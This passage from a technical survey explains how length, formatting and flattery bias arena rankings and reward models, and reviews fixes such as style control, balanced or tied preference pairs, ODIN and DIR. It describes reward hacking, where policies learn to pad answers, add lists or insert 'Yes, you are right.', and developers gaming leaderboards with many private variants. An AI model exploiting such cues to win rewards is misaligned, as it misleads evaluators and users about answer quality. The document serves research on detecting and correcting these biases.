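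The Compar:IA researchers made a similar comparison with four versions of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Formatting control raised the correlation in all four, by between 0.008 and 0.072, though again every interval includes zero. Two of the four versions also had style control, which should add some agreement because similar effects are removed from both rankings. The two studies are compatible. Adjusted rankings may agree slightly better with other people's preferences, but there is no evidence yet that they agree better with measured capability.

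An arena could run a fairer test by mixing in questions that resemble its users' own and have checkable answers. It could then see whether the raw or the adjusted rating better predicts which model answers more of them correctly. The test would cover only factual questions, but its topics and voters would match those behind the ranking.

### Models that always write long answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval's length control only works if a model sometimes writes answers about as long as the baseline's. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this condition, which statisticians call positivity.

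They suspect that the problem affected one of their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in twenty ways, once using answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. That version's answers became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the twenty. The version that improved most on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, gained only 5.08 points. They did not confirm their suspicion by checking how often the suspect model's answers were as short as the baseline's.

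AlpacaEval's penalty on large length coefficients may contribute, because it causes the fit to attribute most of such a model's advantage to strength rather than length. The corrected win rate would then stay close to the raw one.

Arena's shared length coefficient avoids this failure, but it may be inaccurate for a model that always writes long answers. In the Compar:IA votes, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

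D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its usual lengths don't overlap with the baseline's. This would supply answers of comparable length, though asking for brevity can also change the content.

### Choosing a length that scores well

Developers can also use length instructions to raise a score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran it on AlpacaEval with a range of limits. Its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%, compared with 22.9% for the original model. The best setting put the small model about level with Mistral Medium. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But a developer who tries several lengths and reports the best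 one can still gain several points, even with length control.

"Following Length Constraints in Instructions" argues that many prompts have no single right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore put a word limit in the prompt. For each AlpacaEval prompt, they collected answers from three strong models, used the shortest as the opponent and set the limit at its length. Any answer over the limit lost automatically, and an LLM judge compared the rest with the opponent.

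A length limit stops a model from gaining by writing more, but it also tests whether the model follows instructions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct won 38.5% of comparisons and GPT-4o won 35.7%, but GPT-4o broke the limit on 39.0% of prompts, compared with 10.2% for the Llama model. Among answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% and the Llama model about 43%. These last two win rates better measure the quality of the answers, although the two models kept to the limit on different prompts.

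### Llama 4 Maverick

Rankings also influence what developers submit. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the Arena ranked a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that this version was customised to "optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version. The experimental version was among the models that fell when the Arena controlled for tone, emoji and formatting. That September, a standard version of Llama 4 Maverick tied for last place on Scale's leaderboard even after style control, though the voters and opponents there were different.

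In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the release. The Arena let developers test several variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Picking the highest-scoring of many variants raises the score in two ways. First, the winner is partly lucky. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 22 points, the figure for 1,000 votes, the highest score would on average be about 22 points above that variant's true strength. Second, the winner is likely to be the variant whose style voters like most, even if nobody trained it for that.

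Style control reduces the gain from features it measures, such as length and bold text. It can't remove luck, and a developer can still gain from features missing from the regression, as they could with tone until 2025.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Scale lists only publicly available models. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes should correct for luck, but voters will still favour a model whose developer chose its style to please them.

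## Preparing preference data in which style does not predict the winner

Style control adjusts a ranking after people have voted. A reward model developer can instead change the preference pairs before training, so that the longer or more formatted answer no longer tends to win. Discarding some pairs takes the fewest resources, while the most demanding methods take thousands of GPU-hours or millions of extra pairs.

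### How 70% longer winners teach a length preference

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. In each pair one answer is longer by the same amount, and the longer answer wins 700 times. A reward model trained only on which answer was longer would give that answer a bonus equal to its log-odds of winning, ln(700/300), or about 0.85. The bonus would be the same if the dataset had a million pairs and the longer answer won 700,000 times.

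A real reward model sees content as well as style. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose score is a weighted sum of causal features, which make an answer better, and spurious features such as length, which don't. In this model, spurious features can gain weight in two ways. If winners are longer on average, the weight on length rises from the first training step. If length is correlated with the causal features, some of the weight that should go to them goes to length instead, even when winners and losers are equally long on average.

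The two effects can cancel. If voters cared only about quality and the model could measure it exactly, length would add no information and would get no weight. Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length is still a useful clue. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because both effects depend on the make-up of the data, not its size.

### Balancing the pairs

The easiest remedy is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. In the example, the developer would drop 400 of the 700 pairs that the longer answer won, which leaves 600 pairs and a length bonus of zero.

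Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide and balanced each size of difference separately. For example, if more winners were 20 tokens longer than were 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the two matched. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a similar step in the training of the ChatGLM chat models. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) draws pairs from two groups, one with longer winners and one with shorter winners, and adds a length penalty during training.

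Discarding pairs works only if a reward model can still learn quality from the rest. In the example, it removes 40% of the data, and on WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' reward model performed close to chance after balancing. Pairs with long answers may also be unusually informative. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), a reward model trained on the longest 10% of pairs did better on RewardBench than one trained on a random 10%. If longer answers were often longer because they included needed explanation, forcing an even split also removes the credit for that explanation.

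A developer could keep all the pairs by counting each of the 300 pairs with a shorter winner 2.3 times. This would also give more weight to any mistaken votes among those 300.

A balanced model can look worse than a biased one, because ordinary test sets have the same imbalance as the training data. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the longer answer won 58% of the test pairs, so a model could raise its accuracy by favouring longer answers. The paper therefore measured accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter answer won.

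Balancing length also leaves other cues in place. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines data in which one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. Training on this data raised a chat model's reward accuracy without a matching improvement in its answers, which suggests that the chat model had learned other differences between the two models' writing.

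Later filtering can undo the balance too. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) audited a pool of human preference pairs in which the shorter answer won 40.3% of the time. In the 10% of pairs rated most useful by TracIn, a method that estimates how useful each training example is, the shorter answer won 80.6% of the time. The audit doesn't show whether this skew harmed the resulting models, but developers should recheck the balance after every filtering step.

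### Adding ties that differ only in style

Moya and colleagues keep the original pairs and add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers with different styles. They choose the winner of each tie at random. If a model scores one answer m points above the other, its average loss on the tie is

−½ ln(1/(1 + e^−m)) − ½ ln(1/(1 + e^m))

This is lowest when m is zero, so ties push the weight on style towards zero. They don't push directly on the weights for quality, because the two answers have the same content.

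The table shows what happens to the length bonus in the example. In every row except the last, tied answers differ in length by as much as the answers in the original pairs.

| Training data | Pairs won by the longer answer | Length bonus | Predicted wins for the longer of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pairs | 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 70% |
| With 500 ties | 950 of 1,500 | 0.55 | 63% |
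| With 1,000 ties | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.41 | 60% |
| With 3,000 ties | 2,200 of 4,000 | 0.20 | 55% |
| With 1,000 ties that have twice the length gap | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.16 | 54% |

Moya and colleagues derive an approximate upper limit for the share of the style weight that remains:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

α is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ is the average squared style difference in those pairs, and σ² is the same average for the ties. With equal numbers of ordinary pairs and ties and equal style differences, the limit is one half, close to the ratio in the fall from 0.85 to 0.41. Doubling the style differences in the ties quadruples σ² and lowers the limit to one fifth. A few ties with large style differences can lower the limit more than many ties with small ones.

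Ties weaken the preference for longer answers but don't remove it. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a remaining bonus of 0.16 would multiply the optimal policy's odds of writing the longer answer by more than 50.

Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating decided which was better, but in the training data the better hotel also tended to differ in irrelevant details such as lobby size and chain tier. Ordinary training gave 92% accuracy when that link held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. Training with ties added gave 92%, 83% and 87%.

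The choice of ties affects accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then keeps the ties whose two answers that model scores most unequally. The model learns nothing from a tie whose answers it already scores equally. On a similar hotel task with the link reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy and 500 random ones gave 74.6%. In a second task, where the safer answer usually had more emoji in training and fewer in the test, chosen ties gave 68.4% and random ones 59.3%.

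In both tasks the researchers knew which features were irrelevant. The theory also assumes that changing a spurious feature would not change anyone's preference, which is false for some presentation features. When Bharadwaj and colleagues held content fixed, people chose the version with a list about 90% of the time, and random labels on such pairs would train a reward model to ignore that preference. Ties are therefore appropriate only for features that a developer has decided not to count.

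Someone also has to establish that the two answers are equally good. According to the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, training on ties judged by careful raters can reduce the weight on cues that fool only careless raters, but not on cues that fool careful ones too. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) avoids hand-made ties by automatically finding pairs that agree on the facts. It cancels the average style difference between winners and losers, but doesn't remove the part of the bias that comes from the correlation between style and factual accuracy.

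Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that balanced datasets and added examples often work but tend to be ad hoc and may lack formal guarantees. Moya and colleagues give a guarantee for ties, but it covers only simple models with small score differences.

### Giving the worse answer the better style

A developer can also add pairs in which a well-presented answer loses because it is wrong. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built *OffsetBias*, an early dataset of 8,504 such pairs. For about a third of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote the losing answer as a polished response to a slightly different question, and the winning answer came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing losing answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The researchers discarded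 about 60% of what the models generated, either because the intended losing answer was accidentally right or because two judge models easily judged the pair correctly.

Park and colleagues trained a copy of an existing reward model on these pairs and some of its original data, then merged the copy's parameters with the original's. The average score on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. Within the benchmark, the score rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on hard chat questions and fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on ordinary ones.

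Unlike a tie, such a pair trains the model to score the richer style lower. Park and colleagues warn that their dataset introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they advise using it only alongside other preference data. GPT-4 wrote most of the losing answers, so a model could do well partly by learning to reject GPT-4's style.

A small number of these pairs may not be enough. The dataset that Wang and colleagues used already includes OffsetBias pairs, yet the reward model they trained on the unmodified data still did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

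### Editing one quality at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that teach a reward model what should change its score and ties that teach it what should not. To make the pairs, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version wins the pair.

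For the ties, Crome takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so neither should score higher, whatever its length or layout. Nobody has to list the style features in advance. However, the model could learn to ignore style only when an answer is irrelevant.

The reward model minimises

−Σ ln P(winner preferred) − λ Σ ½ [ln P(A preferred) + ln P(B preferred)]

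where the first sum covers the original and edited pairs, the second covers the ties between answers A and B, and λ is 1. Before training, the researchers discard added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges confidently and correctly.

The Crome researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the editing and trained a model based on Gemma 2 9B to compare two answers directly. The model averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds neutral pairs. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. When the researchers trained the same base model to score answers one at a time, RRM did better than Crome on the hard chat questions, with 69.2% to 65.8%.

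Crome also did better than the other two on texts altered without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding punctuation. Training with edited pairs but no ties did worse than every version that included ties. However, these tests don't isolate length and formatting. RM-Bench does, but Wang and colleagues point out that Crome has no results on it.

The main cost is generating and checking the edits. The average score was 85.2% with the smaller Gemma 3 27B as editor, which suggests that a developer could save money by using a smaller editor, with a modest drop in score. The edits may also change style along with substance, since making an answer more complete usually makes it longer.

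### Reweighting pairs by their effect on the bias

Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, keeps the same pairs and weights each one according to its measured influence on the bias. They first train a reward model on the unmodified data, then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each version they record the loss on every training pair and on each of RM-Bench's three groups of comparisons.

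If versions of the model with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss where style favours the wrong answer, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss there too. The pair's susceptibility is the measured strength of this effect. To make the model gain less from style, the researchers aimed for a higher loss where style favours the right answer and a lower loss in the other two cases. They then calculated the smallest set of weight changes that should produce these three changes in loss. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs.

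They then retrained the model on the weighted pairs. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Weighted, with one target for all tasks | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Weighted, with a target for each type of task | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

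The single target greatly reduced accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, where the right answer is to help. When style favoured that answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had sharply reduced the weights of these pairs, partly because of their length. Restoring the weights to 1 cut the loss from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain against style bias. Using a separate target for each type of task nearly avoided the problem but lowered accuracy more on RewardBench2.

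The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gains may be smaller on other tests of style. They also consulted RewardBench2 when choosing their settings. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPU-hours, and every new target requires another full training run. A developer can spread this computation over several models by reusing the weights. Where style favoured the wrong answer, the same weights raised accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

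Wang and colleagues say the usual practice in industry is to collect more pairs and filter them with human and machine labour. The Skywork-Reward-V2 developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. When style favoured the wrong answer, their best model trained on that selection was 30 points more accurate than the best reweighted model based on Gemma 2 9B, which was trained on about 75,000 pairs. The two also differ in their starting model, but a gap this large suggests that reweighting can't replace a large and carefully chosen dataset.

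## Training reward models with separate quality and style scores

A developer can also leave the preference pairs alone and change the reward model. The model computes a quality score and a style score for each answer and is trained so that their sum predicts which answer people chose. The developer then trains the chat model on the quality score alone. If the style score captures people's preference for long answers, the quality score doesn't need to reflect it.

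Fitting the sum of the two scores does not by itself separate them. In the example where the longer answer wins 700 of 1,000 pairs, the best length bonus is 0.85, and the training loss is the same whether the model puts that bonus in the style score, in the quality score or partly in each. Methods need something else to push length into the style score, and they differ mainly in what they use.

### A small model that learns the shortcut

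In an early design, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023, *Loose lips sink ships*) trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a separate one with 560 million. They combined the two as a product of experts, which multiplies the models' predictions so that each can specialise. On a log scale, this means adding their scores.

The training loss has no term for length. The small model learns length because its low capacity and higher learning rate favour simple patterns, and because the researchers add random noise to its input, which obscures the meaning of the words but not their number. Only the main model gives rewards during reinforcement learning.

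In one experiment, training with an ordinary reward model made the policy's answers 34% longer than the starting model's, while training with the main expert made them 14% longer. When human annotators compared the two policies, the one trained with the main expert won 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The small model seemed to learn to reward length. A policy trained on its scores alone wrote answers about as long as those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, but an outside reward model scored them below the starting model's.

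The separation was only partial. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA. With this design, the developer does not have to name the style feature in advance, but also cannot control what the small model learns. The discarded score could therefore also capture easy signs of quality, such as staying on topic.

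### ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use one model and tell it explicitly which score should follow length. An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer, a list of weights that turns the model's internal representation h of an answer into one number. ODIN has two such layers, which share the same h:

quality score Q = W_Q · h

length score L = W_L · h

Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the ranking loss of an ordinary reward model, applied to Q + L.

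The second loss ties L to length and breaks the link between Q and length:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The model computes these correlations over a batch of answers, once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when L increases linearly with the number of tokens and Q has no linear correlation with it.

The third loss is |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. The two scores then depend on different directions in h. Setting W_Q to zero would also make this loss zero and remove the correlation between Q and length, but it would make the quality score useless. ODIN normalises the weights to prevent this.

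The researchers trained a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than guessing, where they preferred the shorter one.

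One explanation is that longer answers in this dataset were often better. Another is that the loss measures correlation across a batch, where most answers reply to different prompts. Hard questions may get long answers that score low, while the longer of two answers to the same question may still score higher. These patterns could cancel out across the batch and leave a preference for length within each pair. A policy could then still raise its score by writing longer answers.

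### ODIN's policy results

To test whether the quality score produced a better chat model, the researchers trained many policies with different settings. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B. They then plotted the best score at each average answer length, so that a policy couldn't look better just by writing more.

At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary policies received extra tuning, including limits on the reward and a fixed penalty per token. This held for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. However, GPT-4 compared most of these policies only with the starting model, not with each other.

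In a small human study, eight college students compared answers from the best ODIN policy with answers from the best policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They judged answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a wider margin when the answers were longer. The study therefore shows an advantage over a length penalty, which is a stronger baseline than an uncorrected reward model.

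Scores on tests with known answers hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ODIN's policies scored about 34.6%, the ordinary policies about 33.8% and the starting model 32.7%.

ODIN needs a signal to train the style score. The paper cites earlier work showing that a model can't, in general, learn to separate such factors without supervision or built-in assumptions, so it considers only cases in which every score except one has its own signal. Length works because a program can count tokens. Tone or confidence would need a classifier, and the separation could be no better than the classifier's labels. The quality score is whatever remains, so it still includes every unmeasured style feature. Training can then push the policy towards those features instead. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported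 enough evidence to rule this out.

### Bold type and lists

Formatting can also be counted. It is much rarer than length in preference data, but a reward model can still learn to favor it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) started from a dataset without bold type or lists and added pairs containing the same answer with and without the format, with the formatted version marked as preferred. It then tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind.

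| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough because the two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the model could learn nothing else from them. In ordinary data, where answers also differ in content, the same number of pairs would probably have less effect. Still, the result shows that a small batch of careless labels can affect the model.

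Deleting the formatted examples from the training data did not stop policies from learning to use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with four of these reward models, including the one whose data contained no bold type or lists. All four policies used both formats more than the starting model, which already used them often.

They reused ODIN's second output but replaced length with a different count, such as the number of bold words or list items. Bold type appears in fewer than 2% of answers, so a batch of 128 may contain two with bold type, which makes the correlation very unreliable, or none, which makes it undefined. They therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipped the correlation loss for any batch without it.

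The table shows the effect of this change. Its last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers removed pairs in which only one answer had the format.

| Training | Bold version preferred | List version preferred | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Second output for bold | 56.0% | not given | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
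| The same, with sorted pairs | 54.5% | not given | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Second output for bold and lists, with sorted pairs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| All pairs with either format deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and the reward model became worse at everything else. Using a second output with sorted pairs removed almost all of the formatting preference with little loss elsewhere. Whether this is a success depends on what the score should mean, because a reward model that scores answers the same with or without lists no longer matches the readers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who strongly preferred lists.

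### Removing what a classifier can detect

A correlation of zero between quality score and length rules out only a straight-line relationship. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and receive quality scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2. The correlation is exactly zero, but a policy that writes 300-token answers would gain a point by writing 100 more tokens.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another and is zero only when the two are independent. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so the paper's method, DIR, uses a small classifier to estimate an upper bound on it.

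The classifier sees h, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the preferred and the rejected answer. From this it predicts a label b, for instance whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The reward model's loss is then the ranking loss plus λ times

average over pairs i of [log q(bᵢ | hᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | hᵢ)]

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The first term measures how well the classifier's prediction for a pair fits that pair's own label, and the second how well it fits the labels of all the pairs in the batch. If h contains no information about length, the terms are equal and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. DIR therefore has no style score to discard, because it tries to remove the style information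 from the representation itself.

DIR largely removed the reward model's bias toward formatting. Li, Cheng and colleagues followed the recipe of Zhang and colleagues for a dataset with added bold and list pairs. The ordinary model preferred the bold version in 89.0% of cases and the list version in 92.5%, and DIR reduced these to 51.2% and 52.0%. DIR was more accurate than the two-output model on hard chat questions (80.1%), safety (89.6%) and reasoning (92.2%), but its accuracy fell to 93.0% on ordinary chat. The figures for the other methods are identical to those in *From Lists to Emojis*, where the reward models started from Llama 3 8B, whereas DIR started from Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is therefore not quite fair, and some of the gain may come from the newer starting model.

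Length bias was harder to reduce, and the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The ordinary model favoured longer answers even though the preferred texts in its training data were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707). This suggests that some of the preference came from elsewhere, perhaps from the language model it was built on.

The policy trained with DIR nevertheless wrote shorter answers than the baseline policy, averaging 679 tokens against 754, and an LLM judge preferred its answers in 54.3% of comparisons. Its average score on nine tests with known answers rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three-quarters of that rise came from one test, TriviaQA, and without it the average gain would be 0.9 points.

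A developer can correct several features at once by adding a classifier for each. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right." to part of the training data, more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then measured accuracy on the RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer has the richer style. The ordinary model scored 39.9%, the model with a length classifier 44.3%, and the model with both length and flattery classifiers 46.9%, so even the last model chose the wrong answer more often than not.

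### Rewards that don't vary with length

Ideally, changing only the length of an answer would not change the score a reward model gives it. Training for this directly would require long and short versions of every answer, which are hard to make. A model that met this ideal would also give scores with the same distribution at every length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead use this condition, which they can check in ordinary data.

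They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty for each pair of bins whose scores differ. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that compares their shapes as well as their averages. The loss is

ranking loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

This version can penalize a reward model that is already correct. Suppose the correct score is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and the longer answer wins 70% of the pairs. A perfect model would give the longer answers an average of 0.7 and the shorter ones 0.3, so it would incur a penalty even though it does not use length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried a conditional version, which compares the bins separately for winners and for losers. In the example, all the winners score 1 and all the losers score 0, so the conditional penalty is zero.

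The conditional penalty did much better than the simple one in a test of flattery. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the rest. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the trained model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the simple penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

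The conditional version was worse in other cases. On film reviews whose sentiment was correlated with a mention of music, it lowered the policy's accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74.0% to 55.7%, while the simple penalty raised it to 88.4%.

On length, the researchers report that policies trained with either penalty did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. As with ODIN, they measured each policy's wins against the starting model.

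Equal score distributions across length bins are necessary for a score to be unaffected by length, but not sufficient. If the longer answers in the data were worse by 0.4 points on average, a model that added 0.4 for length would give similar scores in every bin, but padding an answer would still raise its score.

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model can isolate the part of a text that style doesn't affect. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the text from them. They require one group of these variables to be independent of a measured stand-in for the unwanted feature, such as answer length. They then train a reward model using only this group as input.

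According to their first theorem, this group contains exactly the information in the text that is independent of the stand-in, given enough data, a flexible enough model, and a stand-in that affects all the unwanted variables strongly enough. When the stand-in is length, a reward model that uses only this information can't fully reward completeness, because more complete answers are usually longer.

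The second theorem uses several annotators whose criteria differ, and it requires no measured feature. It recovers the criteria they all share. These match quality only if every annotator cares about all aspects of quality and no unwanted feature influences every annotator. If they all prefer long answers, for example, length gets counted as part of quality.

The experiments used BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, and covered flattery and irrelevant concepts but not length or markdown. In the flattery test, the reward model's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary model and 54% for the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the representation into a causal and a non-causal part. It uses adversarial training to strip the non-causal part of anything that predicts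 the reward, and its tests cover length as well as flattery.

### When the quality score loses quality

If better answers really are longer, forcing the quality score to have no correlation with length makes the reward model penalise length. Suppose true quality q and length z each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. A quality score equal to q would break ODIN's rule. The closest score that obeys it is q − 0.3z, which leaves 0.3z for the length score. The two scores still sum to q, so the ranking loss is unchanged. But once the developer discards the length score, the longer of two equally good answers scores 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation of extra length.

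Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this happens in practice, because readers want detail for some questions and brevity for others. "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their reward model has the two outputs of ODIN and a third that reads only the prompt and sets a weight w for length:

score = Q + w(prompt) × L

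If the shorter answer leads by 0.3 on quality and the longer one leads by 1 on length, the shorter answer scores higher overall when length has a weight of 0.1, and the longer one scores higher when the weight is 0.6. The third output adds almost no computation, and the whole model takes 0.75% longer than an ordinary reward model to score an answer.

They compared four reward models trained on WebGPT, the dataset on which Singhal and colleagues' reward model had relied heavily on length. The last two columns describe the policies they trained with each model. GPT-4o judged each policy's wins, ties and losses against the policy trained with the ordinary model.

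| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Average answer length | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | not applicable |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 41%, 31% |
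| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 35%, 28% |

ODIN lost 4.3 points of accuracy here, compared with 0.9 on its developers' data. Some of that loss may be harmless, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the question needed. This gives the ordinary model an advantage on the "length-sensitive" pairs, as on other imbalanced test sets. The win rates are also uncertain, because GPT-4o's judgments may be biased towards longer answers. Judging by the percentages, the test also probably used only about 100 prompts, so 37 wins against 28 losses could be luck.

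Better evidence for the prompt-dependent weight comes from a test on questions about academia, cooking, baking and law. The new model relied more on length in the categories where people's ratings followed length more closely, while ODIN relied little on it in all four. But those ratings may partly reflect the tendency to judge answers by length that the correction is meant to remove.

Adding length back also restores some of the incentive to pad. Wherever w is positive, extra tokens raise L and therefore the reward, even if they add nothing useful. The weight also doesn't set a length at which the answer should stop. In the experiment, the policy's answers grew from 198 tokens to 228, compared with 261 under the ordinary reward model.

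A developer can use questions with known answers to check whether discarding the style score also discards information about quality. In some pairs, the correct answer should be longer because it includes a step the reader needs, and in others it should be shorter because the wrong answer is padded. If the quality score alone does worse than the sum of the two scores on the first kind of pair, the style score contained useful information, and a prompt-dependent weight may be worth trying. If the quality score beats the sum on the second kind and matches it on the first, the developer can safely discard the style score. The test should also include an ordinary reward model, because Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that some combinations of model and dataset don't produce a length bias.

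## Correcting a finished reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and they may have neither the preference data nor the budget to retrain it. They can still correct its scores. The simplest corrections need only the score and length of each answer, while others change the network's internal activations as it processes the answer.

### A fixed length penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a constant amount for each unit of length:

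corrected score = R(x, y) − α|y|

where |y| is the answer's length and α sets the strength. A common setting is 0.001 per character, which takes one point off for every 1,000 characters.

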